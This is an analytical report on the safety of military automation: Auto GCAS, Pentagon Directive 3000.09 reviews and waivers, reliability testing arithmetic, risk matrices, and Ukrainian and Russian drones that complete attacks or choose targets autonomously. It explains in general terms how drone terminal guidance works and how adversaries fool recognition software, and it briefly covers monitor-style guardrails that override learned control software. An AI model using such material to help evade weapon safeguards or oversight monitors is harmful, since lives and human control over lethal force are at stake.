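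None of these figures is a rate per flying hour, so they can't separate the effect of Auto GCAS from changes in how much the Air Force flew. The system was working by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of a study of earlier crashes that had a similar flaw. According to Air Combat Command, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that study in 2003 and found that it "did not have denominators", meaning that it counted accidents without the totals needed to turn them into rates.

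The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. Twelve rescues are too few to confirm this, because a system that failed one time in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But an unconscious pilot would probably crash without the system, so even one that failed that often would save many lives.

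The Michigan crash shows both the need for the system and its limits. The pilot had more than 1,000 hours in the F-16. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) concluded that he became disoriented at night in cloud and failed to recover. His jet had an older function that only warns of the ground. It would not have warned him, because it depended on a radar altimeter in the jet's belly that could not measure height at such an extreme angle. At 7,500 feet, a wings-level pull at 7g would still have got him out of the dive within about 2,000 feet.

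Auto GCAS might have saved him, even though it pulls less hard. However, it needs precise navigation data. His GPS was not tracking satellites, and he had been trying to realign the jet's navigation system in flight, so the "do no harm" rule might have kept Auto GCAS from acting that night.

Many aircraft still lack the system, which leaves their crews at greater risk. In October 2024 a US Navy EA-18G flew into terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides*. In a budget request quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy said Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal crashes of its F/A-18s over two decades. The Navy now plans to begin installing the system, Aviation Week reports.

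### Rule-based automation, not machine learning

Hobbs and Li point out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning or neural network. Engineers wrote its rules and can inspect all of them. Its record is good evidence that taking control away from a person can reduce risk, but weak evidence that a model trained on data would do as well.

Patriot's software was also rule-based, so using rules does not by itself make a system safe. Auto GCAS has to work out where the ground is, and the ground doesn't move, whereas Patriot had to identify objects while an enemy might be trying to confuse it. A mistaken launch can also kill a crew, while a mistaken recovery is usually just unpleasant for the pilot for a few seconds.

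Engineers hope to use a similar arrangement to keep learned software within limits. One component flies the aircraft, and a simpler one overrides it when it is about to break a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues see a big advantage in this, because engineers can verify the simpler component without proving how the complicated one will behave.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a version of automatic collision avoidance on a modified F-16. Their software gradually blends the pilot's commands with a safe backup manoeuvre as the jet nears a limit. It kept the jet within its limits in all fourteen test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. They designed it to supervise AI pilots too, although a human flew these tests.

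Automatic collision avoidance works when engineers can calculate the danger, for example from height above ground, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether a person in a doorway is a civilian.

### Arkin's case for machines that can wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of the view that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that these weapons need only behave better than human soldiers, who often behave badly. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and Marines reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

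Much of Arkin's argument concerns self-defence. A soldier who waits to be certain that someone is a threat may be killed, so soldiers sometimes shoot when they are unsure. A robot can wait, move closer or let the other side fire first, because losing it costs only money. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin also cites the Vincennes crew, who misread their data in an error known as "scenario fulfilment".

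The Tornado shootdown partly supports Arkin, because the Patriot crew fired to protect themselves. With nobody at the battery, waiting would have put only equipment at risk. But Patriot's purpose is to protect other people, and waiting can also endanger people when a machine guards a base or a convoy. An army may also want an expensive machine to defend itself. Arkin's argument is strongest for cheap robots that operate ahead of the troops.

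Human Rights Watch has objected since 2012 that a machine without fear also lacks compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing people they could lawfully shoot or have orders to shoot. Nobody has good figures on how often fear leads soldiers to kill civilians or how often compassion stops them.

Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" resembles Auto GCAS. It is software that would block any attack that breaks the laws of war or the force's own rules. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, replies that such software would have to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that the law mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants, which gives a programmer little to measure. This is a serious problem for weapons aimed at people, but less so for weapons that attack ships at sea. Arkin accepts that the technology is not ready, and has supported a moratorium until it is.

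### Can AI make strikes safer for civilians?

AI could also protect civilians without choosing any targets. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that automation could make commanders more aware of nearby civilians, improve estimates of a strike's effects and help weapons hit the targets people had chosen. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a US research organisation, studied how past strikes had harmed civilians and suggested specific tools in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). One would alert a crew when people enter the target area after planners have estimated the likely harm. Another would recognise protective symbols, such as those on hospitals.

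Like Auto GCAS, these tools intervene only to prevent harm, and a false alarm usually delays or cancels a strike. But a crew may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that no civilians are there, and look less carefully themselves. This automation bias could reduce the benefit. There is no public count of civilians saved by such tools to compare with the thirteen pilots.

Accuracy in testing may not carry over to combat. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental missile-recognition model that had learned from images taken at one angle. On images from another angle, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. The change in angle is an example of distribution shift, and misplaced confidence makes the problem worse because operators have no reason to check. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly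 identified tanks about 84 per cent of the time, while the algorithms in Maven, a Pentagon targeting system, managed about 60 per cent. In snow, the algorithms' accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer models are probably better, but a fair test would need to compare them with people in the same bad weather.

A precise weapon also doesn't help when the target is wrong. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated air strikes in Iraq by the US-led coalition, which relied heavily on guided weapons. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of those cases, they found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby. Software might have prevented some of these deaths by comparing old intelligence with recent images, but it might have repeated the mistakes if it had been trained on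 the same intelligence.

Greater precision can also lead commanders to approve strikes they would once have rejected, such as those in a crowded town, just as faster targeting can increase the number of strikes. Enough extra strikes would cancel out the benefit of greater accuracy. Armed forces don't usually record which strikes they would have rejected with a less accurate weapon, so the size of this effect is hard to estimate.

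## How the Pentagon tests and approves an autonomous weapon

Before a US military unit can use most new autonomous weapons, three senior officials have to agree that failures will be rare enough to accept. Department of Defense policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, calls this the senior review. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. The current version dates from January 2023. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed that text in August 2026, two months after the White House ordered an update. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

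### Who signs, and what they check

Senior officials review each weapon twice. Before formal development begins, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US armed forces. Before it enters service, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises the officials.

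At the development stage, officials have only a design to judge. They must verify that it lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator what to do. Such limits reduce what Scharre calls damage potential.

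Before the weapon is fielded, the officials need evidence that testers have assessed it in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and that operators have adequate training and controls they can understand. They also need evidence that someone is watching for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

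The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Its standard is "sufficient confidence", with more demanding tests for weapons whose mistakes would do more damage. The research chief must oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so other documents may contain numbers. Neither checklist requires officials to compare the weapon with whatever it would replace. They could therefore approve a weapon that makes more mistakes than the old one, or reject one that would have saved lives, without anyone having checked.

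### Exemptions and waivers

Many weapons don't need the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Human-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks, and select only objects, not people, as targets. Non-lethal devices that act on equipment without physical force are exempt too, which would include some jammers. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons.

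The exemption for defensive weapons most likely covers Patriot when it protects a base from missiles. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since these systems have been in service for decades and people are too slow to do the job by hand. But Patriot was doing that kind of job when it killed three airmen in 2003, so decades of defensive service do little to guarantee that a weapon is safe. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review. A commander who wants to use one outside its exempt role needs senior approval, and so does a developer who substantially changes the software, targets or surroundings of a weapon that has already passed.

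The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the reviewing officials can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, and Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for keeping the provision in 2023. The directive's chapter on testing still applies under a waiver, so the developers would still have to test the weapon, but three senior officials from outside the programme would no longer have to check the results and approve it.

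Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to tell it more about autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace the changes through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed, and the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. The Pentagon need not tell Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end, which Basumallik and colleagues identify as a gap.

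The public knows very little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no weapon had met the criteria, or every weapon that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the 2023 revision. They were little more open three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Even a record with no rejections wouldn't prove the review was lax, because a strict review may discourage developers from submitting weak proposals.

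### What a clean test record can show

The simplest evidence that failures are rare is a long run of tests without one. Ruling out a failure rate of *p* takes about 3/*p* independent trials without a failure, because the chance of a clean record after *n* trials is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Turned round, the same rule gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open:

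**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials**

After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or about 30 failures in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. More trials lower this upper limit, but never to zero. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if the weapon fails once. If engineers change the software in response to that failure, it is debatable whether the earlier trials still count.

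No force will fire 30,000 guided missiles to test them, because at a notional $1 million each that would cost $30 billion. Testers fire a few and simulate the rest, so the result depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. They can check this only against the few real shots.

Showing that a weapon is better than a poor alternative takes much less testing than showing that it almost never fails. If the older munition hits the wrong thing once in 50 shots, 150 trials without such an error are enough to show, at the same level of confidence, that the new one does so less often. Testing whether AI adds risk may therefore take far fewer trials, but only if somebody has measured the older weapon's error rate and that rate is not already very low.

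### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli applied this arithmetic to an extreme case, software such as an airliner's flight controls. Engineers want such software to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing this would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or 34 years with ten thousand copies running day and night.

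Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to record how quickly testers find and fix bugs and extrapolate to future failures, but they found that this also needs far too much testing when the target failure rate is so low. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This works well if the versions fail independently, but testers would again have to observe an enormous number of runs to confirm that joint failures are as rare as independence implies.

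In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported evidence against assuming that separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Across a million test cases, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict, in part because some cases were hard for everyone. Using different suppliers for two target-recognition models might therefore help less than a buyer expects, especially if both suppliers train on similar images.

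Testing is still useful for weapons. A munition that hit the wrong thing once in 10,000 uses would be very good compared with most of the alternatives, and that standard is far easier to test than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued that testing alone can't demonstrate that software is extremely reliable, not that nobody can write such software. Engineers can sometimes fill the gap by analysing the code, as they did with the simple recovery manoeuvre in Auto GCAS. This is much harder for a neural network that recognises tanks, because nobody can write down exactly what every tank looks like to a camera and prove that the network matches the description.

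### When the war differs from the test

The 3/*n* bound depends on the trial conditions matching those of use, the trials being independent, and the weapon staying the same. None of these assumptions can be relied on in a war.

Distribution shift is the most familiar problem. A weapon might never fail in clear weather but pick the wrong target one time in 20 in snow. If its developers test it 1,000 times in clear weather, it will pass every time, and they will calculate an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate. If a tenth of its missions then take place in snow, its overall failure rate will be 0.5 per cent. The bound was correct for clear weather, and more tests in clear weather would have lowered it further without revealing the failures in snow.

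The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside those the designers intended. A long record without failures is evidence of reliability, but testers have to change the conditions deliberately to get evidence of robustness, and they can only try the changes they think of.

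Test runs can also be less independent than they look. A thousand runs against the same ten vehicles on the same range may provide little more information than a few dozen. This is easy to overlook in simulation, because a computer can produce a million runs that differ only slightly.

An enemy makes matters worse by looking for conditions in which the weapon fails. Suppose it works perfectly in 999 kinds of scene out of 1,000 and always fails in the remaining one. If testers pick scenes at random, its average failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and it has a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. But an enemy who discovers the bad scene can recreate it every day, and the failure rate will then approach 100 per cent, however low the average that testers measured.

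Scharre gives a real example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers had spent six days teaching a robot to detect US Marines as they walked around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight.

Those Marines only had to avoid detection. An enemy might also try to make a weapon attack the wrong people. Gallego asked the Pentagon how it was guarding against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and whether adversaries might use such incidents to turn host countries against US bases. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", but the testers have to guess how an enemy will adapt to a weapon it has not yet seen.

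Software updates partly solve this problem. When an enemy finds a new trick, engineers can retrain the model, and the directive requires developers to show that they can do this quickly. But the updated weapon is not quite the one that passed the tests. Retraining a neural network to recognise a new decoy can also change how it responds to unrelated things. The directive therefore requires testers to check that an update has not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. These checks can catch recurring failures, but a force that updates its weapons every week can't run 30,000 new trials each time. It has to choose between software with a long test record and software that can handle the enemy's latest methods.

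### Deciding which risks to accept

Military safety engineers start from the assumption that some risk will remain. The directive refers developers to MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, which came out in 2012. Under this standard, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, then rate each one by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. A matrix converts the two ratings into a level of risk:

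| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard classes any accident that could kill someone as "catastrophic". On its example scale, "improbable" means less than a one-in-a-million chance over the life of an item. A potentially fatal hazard that is this unlikely still counts as a medium risk, and it stays in the risk matrix unless engineers eliminate it.

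An official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before people face it. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a more senior official must accept serious ones, and the military service's acquisition chief must accept high ones. A representative of the future users must also agree to any serious or high risk. These rules make it clear who accepted the risk, which is useful after an accident. However, the process includes no representative for people who live near the weapon's targets, only one for the troops who will operate it.

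The matrix is also crude, because it puts a single death in the same "catastrophic" category as 290 deaths, the toll of the Vincennes shootdown. Its probability ratings are only as good as the evidence behind them. After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers cannot tell whether the failure rate is one in 500 or one in a million.

The standard states that software's chance of failure is hard to estimate and can't be determined from historical data. For software, it therefore replaces the probability rating with a measure of how much control the program has. Software that could cause a death, and that acts without anyone able to step in, requires the most thorough analysis and testing. If the developers leave that work unfinished, they must record the risk as high. This is a sensible response to the limits that Butler and Finelli described, and careful work does make failures less likely.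 But the standard measures the effort put into that work, so the official who signs still doesn't know how likely failures are.

MIL-STD-882E also ranks ways of reducing risk. Engineers should first try to remove a hazard by changing the design, then add safety devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last because they depend on people doing the right thing every time. A human supervisor whose main job is to catch a weapon's mistakes has the same weakness, as the Patriot crews found, and so belongs near the bottom of the ranking.

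Britain requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The rule comes from workplace safety law, particularly a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This has an advantage over a fixed threshold, because it can require cheap improvements even to a weapon that would meet the threshold. But the rule depends on honest analysis. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

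Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, wants much more than this and has called for "cast-iron guarantees". If that means zero risk, no weapon or soldier can meet the standard. The demand is more useful if it means proving particular properties. Engineers might prove, for example, that a munition's software will never arm the warhead outside a set area. But the proof would assume that the munition's location data is correct, and an enemy can fake navigation signals. Russell himself warns in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a mathematical guarantee is only as good as its assumptions about the real world.

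Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues take the opposite approach in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). They adapt a method that the UN's climate panel uses to assess risk, and combine likelihood and severity in a matrix much like the military one. Unlike in the military process, governments and other affected groups would decide together, in an international forum, how much risk is tolerable, though the paper admits that it is hard to say who belongs in that forum. This seems a more realistic way to regulate weapons that will inevitably fail sometimes. But states with large arsenals would have to let others judge which weapons they may field, and the method still needs estimates of likelihood that testing often can't provide.

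### Whether practice matches the policy

All these procedures require enough people to carry them out. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines. Officials in a senior review must check that an autonomous weapon is consistent with these guidelines. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the Pentagon's 2022 plan for applying them listed 64 tasks, of which 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The plan was therefore about 55 per cent complete, while the Pentagon's target had been 76 per cent by the end of fiscal 2025.

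The division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and the main coordinating council had gone months without meeting. The GAO also found that the Pentagon had no measure of whether responsible AI practices were being adopted, as distinct from whether offices had finished their assigned tasks. This is arguably the most serious finding, since an office can publish a testing guide that no weapons programme follows. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials said some AI weapons and projects don't always adhere closely to the guidelines. The projects in the GAO's survey included target recognition and ways of seeing through camouflage. Reviewers therefore have less information than expected under the directive, though these findings don't show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

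In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office that independently checks the Pentagon's weapons tests, to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said a review had found redundant work and the change would save more than $300 million a year. DOT&E warned in 2010 that Patriot had become too complex for its crews. Under the directive, it sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. The armed services still run most of the tests, but they also want the weapons, and fewer people outside the services now check their conclusions.

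Better testing need not slow weapons programmes. In December 2025 the GAO made 13 recommendations to update the Pentagon's testing policies, partly to get new equipment to troops sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Finding a fault early is usually cheaper than redesigning a finished weapon. The White House memorandum also calls for common testing methods and a dedicated test range for AI, if Congress provides the money.

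The Pentagon's leaders have nonetheless made speed the priority. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The baseline in this argument includes the harm from not having the AI. The argument could well be right for a system that would stop missiles already killing people. It is much weaker as a general rule, because the harm from a three-month delay differs greatly between a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts for people in a town.

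### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The directive is only a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, urges lawmakers to write the revised rules into law. Both chambers' drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence bill cover autonomous weapons, but Congress was still negotiating the bill in early December 2026.

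Basumallik and colleagues compare the drafts as they stood in July. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, compared with the White House's 90 days. The new policy would have to preserve human responsibility for the use of force and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use. The Senate version is far more detailed and would set a legal minimum for the Pentagon's rules. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether they would still be allowed.

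S. 4697, a Senate bill before the U.S. Congress, proposes one way to assign responsibility. It defines a weapon's "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over it. This would make it difficult for senior officers to blame an operator, but the highest-ranking officer is likely to be far from the weapon and to know little about what it is doing at any moment.

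Two provisions might help the Pentagon measure how often a weapon fails, which naming a responsible person does not. The fiscal 2026 act already requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but it defines these as systems with at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a new weapon with a few dozen operators. The drafts for fiscal 2027 also cover the reporting of AI incidents within the Pentagon. These reports could be more useful than another round of tests, because a weapon in service may soon have been used more times than testers could ever run it, and in the conditions that matter. The 3/*n* bound applies to those uses too, but only if units notice and report the failures. The coalition that bombed the Islamic State acknowledged only a small fraction of the civilian deaths that Khan and Gopal found, so a failure rate calculated from its figures would have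 been far too low.

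## Drones in Ukraine that complete attacks on their own

Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Many were small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Most FPV attacks fail, often because the radio link breaks during the final approach. Ukraine and Russia have both responded by handing the last part of the attack to a computer on the drone.

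A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies. Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt wide areas. Ukraine's own jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones too. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes it hard to hit a moving target.

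Both armies also began connecting drones to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. By October 2025, engineers were developing ways to disrupt those drones, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. A drone that guides itself doesn't need a radio link or a cable.

### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is software that flies a drone through its final approach after a person has chosen the target. It usually covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

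CSIS describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, one of the most common Ukrainian systems. The pilot enters a PIN code and flies towards the front, while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. In a jammed zone, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the zone. The pilot then finds a target on the video and locks on to it, and the computer flies the drone down to the selected point. The pilot can make small corrections while the link works, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank, but the drone continues without the pilot if the link fails.

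Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a guidance module from a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target through the video while a second flies the drone towards it. A separate neural network keeps updating the target's outline.

Tracking is necessary because the target may move after the link fails. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour takes ten seconds to cover 250 metres, roughly the range of a portable jammer. In that time a truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour moves 100 metres, so a drone that held its course would miss.

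In the Pentagon's terms these drones are semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target. Anthropic objects to powering fully autonomous weapons with today's AI but accepts partially autonomous ones like these. While the link works, the pilot can turn the drone away if a bystander walks into view, but nobody can once the link fails. However, a jammed drone without guidance may come down anywhere with its warhead, so in a town guidance could reduce the danger to people near the target.

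### How much guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a unit needs about seven drones per hit on average at a 15 per cent success rate and between one and two at 75 per cent.

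These figures come from interviews, not controlled trials. Bondar spoke to dozens of Ukrainian officials and to Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. Breaking Defense (2025) and Euromaidan Press repeated her figures without measuring anything independently.

The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. If guidance raises every pilot's success rate to 75 per cent, an ordinary pilot becomes at least five times as successful, but a very good one only about twice as successful.

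The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. If, for example, only 40 per cent of drones got close enough to lock on and 75 per cent of those hit, the success rate per launch would be 30 per cent, which a skilled pilot can match without guidance. The early evidence was also limited, because the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were only about half a per cent of that year's production.

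Guidance probably helps a lot, since it removes a common cause of failure. But a hit rate counts a drone that hits an ambulance as a failure, the same as one that crashes in an empty field. The important number for civilians is how often drones hit the wrong thing, and neither army is known to publish it.

### How the guidance fails

A tracker can lose its target when smoke, trees or another vehicle blocks it, and may then follow something that looks similar. CSIS lists fast-moving and camouflaged targets as difficult to track. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make targets harder to see on camera, and the densely built towns of eastern Ukraine confuse both software and trained operators. Even when tracking works, soldiers expect the drone to hit somewhere on a tank or trench, not a chosen point on it.

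Both armies also use decoys, such as inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS says AI can identify decoys that fool people, but it also lists decoys among the main problems for recognition software. Both could be true at different times, because engineers retrain their models on new decoys and the other side then builds better ones. A drone that attacks an inflatable tank is wasted but usually does little harm, unless the decoy is next to a house.

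Similar vehicles are a more dangerous source of error. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a tank's model doesn't show which side it belongs to. Soldiers also drive civilian cars and vans. ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, can recognise tanks, artillery, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. These labels are useful to a pilot who decides what to attack, but if the drone had to decide, the label "minivan" would not show who was inside.

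### Drones that choose their own targets

Some drones search an area and attack whatever their software recognises as a target, without a person marking it first. As of late 2026, there is credible but incomplete evidence that both Russia and Ukraine have used them in combat.

The Ukrainian evidence comes from a single test in 2024, which New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the ten drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. The drones had no video link. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських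 військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent to inspect the results found the bodies.

This is fairly weak evidence. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and nobody watched the attacks. The test took place amid heavy fighting near Chasiv Yar, so something else could have killed the two men. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the account as unconfirmed. It is also unclear how well the drones performed compared with human pilots.

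The Russian evidence is stronger. On 6 July 2026 a strike on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia killed a 19-year-old student and two men. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported nine wounded the same day. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian experts and officials told the newspaper.

The investigators examined wreckage from several Russian Molniya drones, small winged aircraft that carry explosives. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The investigators also found stored images of the terrain for navigation, and code that they said showed which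 kinds of target the software could recognise. They believe that operators sent the drones to a place such as a petrol station, where the software chose a target, such as a propane tank.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering. They don't show that AI selected a target, because a drone can also reach a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored images. Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. The code is better evidence, but the public account of it comes from the Ukrainian side. The New York Times photographed modules from two other drones, and its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Bondar told the newspaper that the Nvidia modules were the best evidence yet that Russia was experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland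 tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). That is a more cautious claim than that AI chose the target on 6 July.

It is also debatable whether this drone was autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software chose only where to hit it. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it.

The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). So even if the Ukrainian account is right, the deaths don't seem to have resulted from the software misidentifying something. A human pilot might have hit the same wall, or avoided it and blown up the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people. Autonomy may have added risk mainly by helping the drone reach the city without a radio link that Ukraine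 could jam.

Russia did not need an advanced general-purpose model for these drones. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that Russia lags behind in such models but has invested heavily in narrower military uses. Restrictions on large models would therefore do little to stop weapons like these. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell the modules in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets.

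Officials describe wider use in less detail. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, said in September that Russia had two autonomous drones, the V2U and a new Molniya, and that its software could recognise soldiers by their weapons. He said Ukraine did not yet use the technology on a large scale. The Russian state outlet RT, which had an obvious reason to publicise his remarks, reported them in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026). Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is also testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea. As of August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

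The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the Zaporizhzhia deaths as the first of their kind. There appears to be no documented case in this war of an autonomous drone attacking its own side's troops. But the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a drone without a link to its operator sends back no video and usually destroys itself, and an army that hit its own soldiers would have little reason to announce it.

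### The Kargu-2 report from Libya

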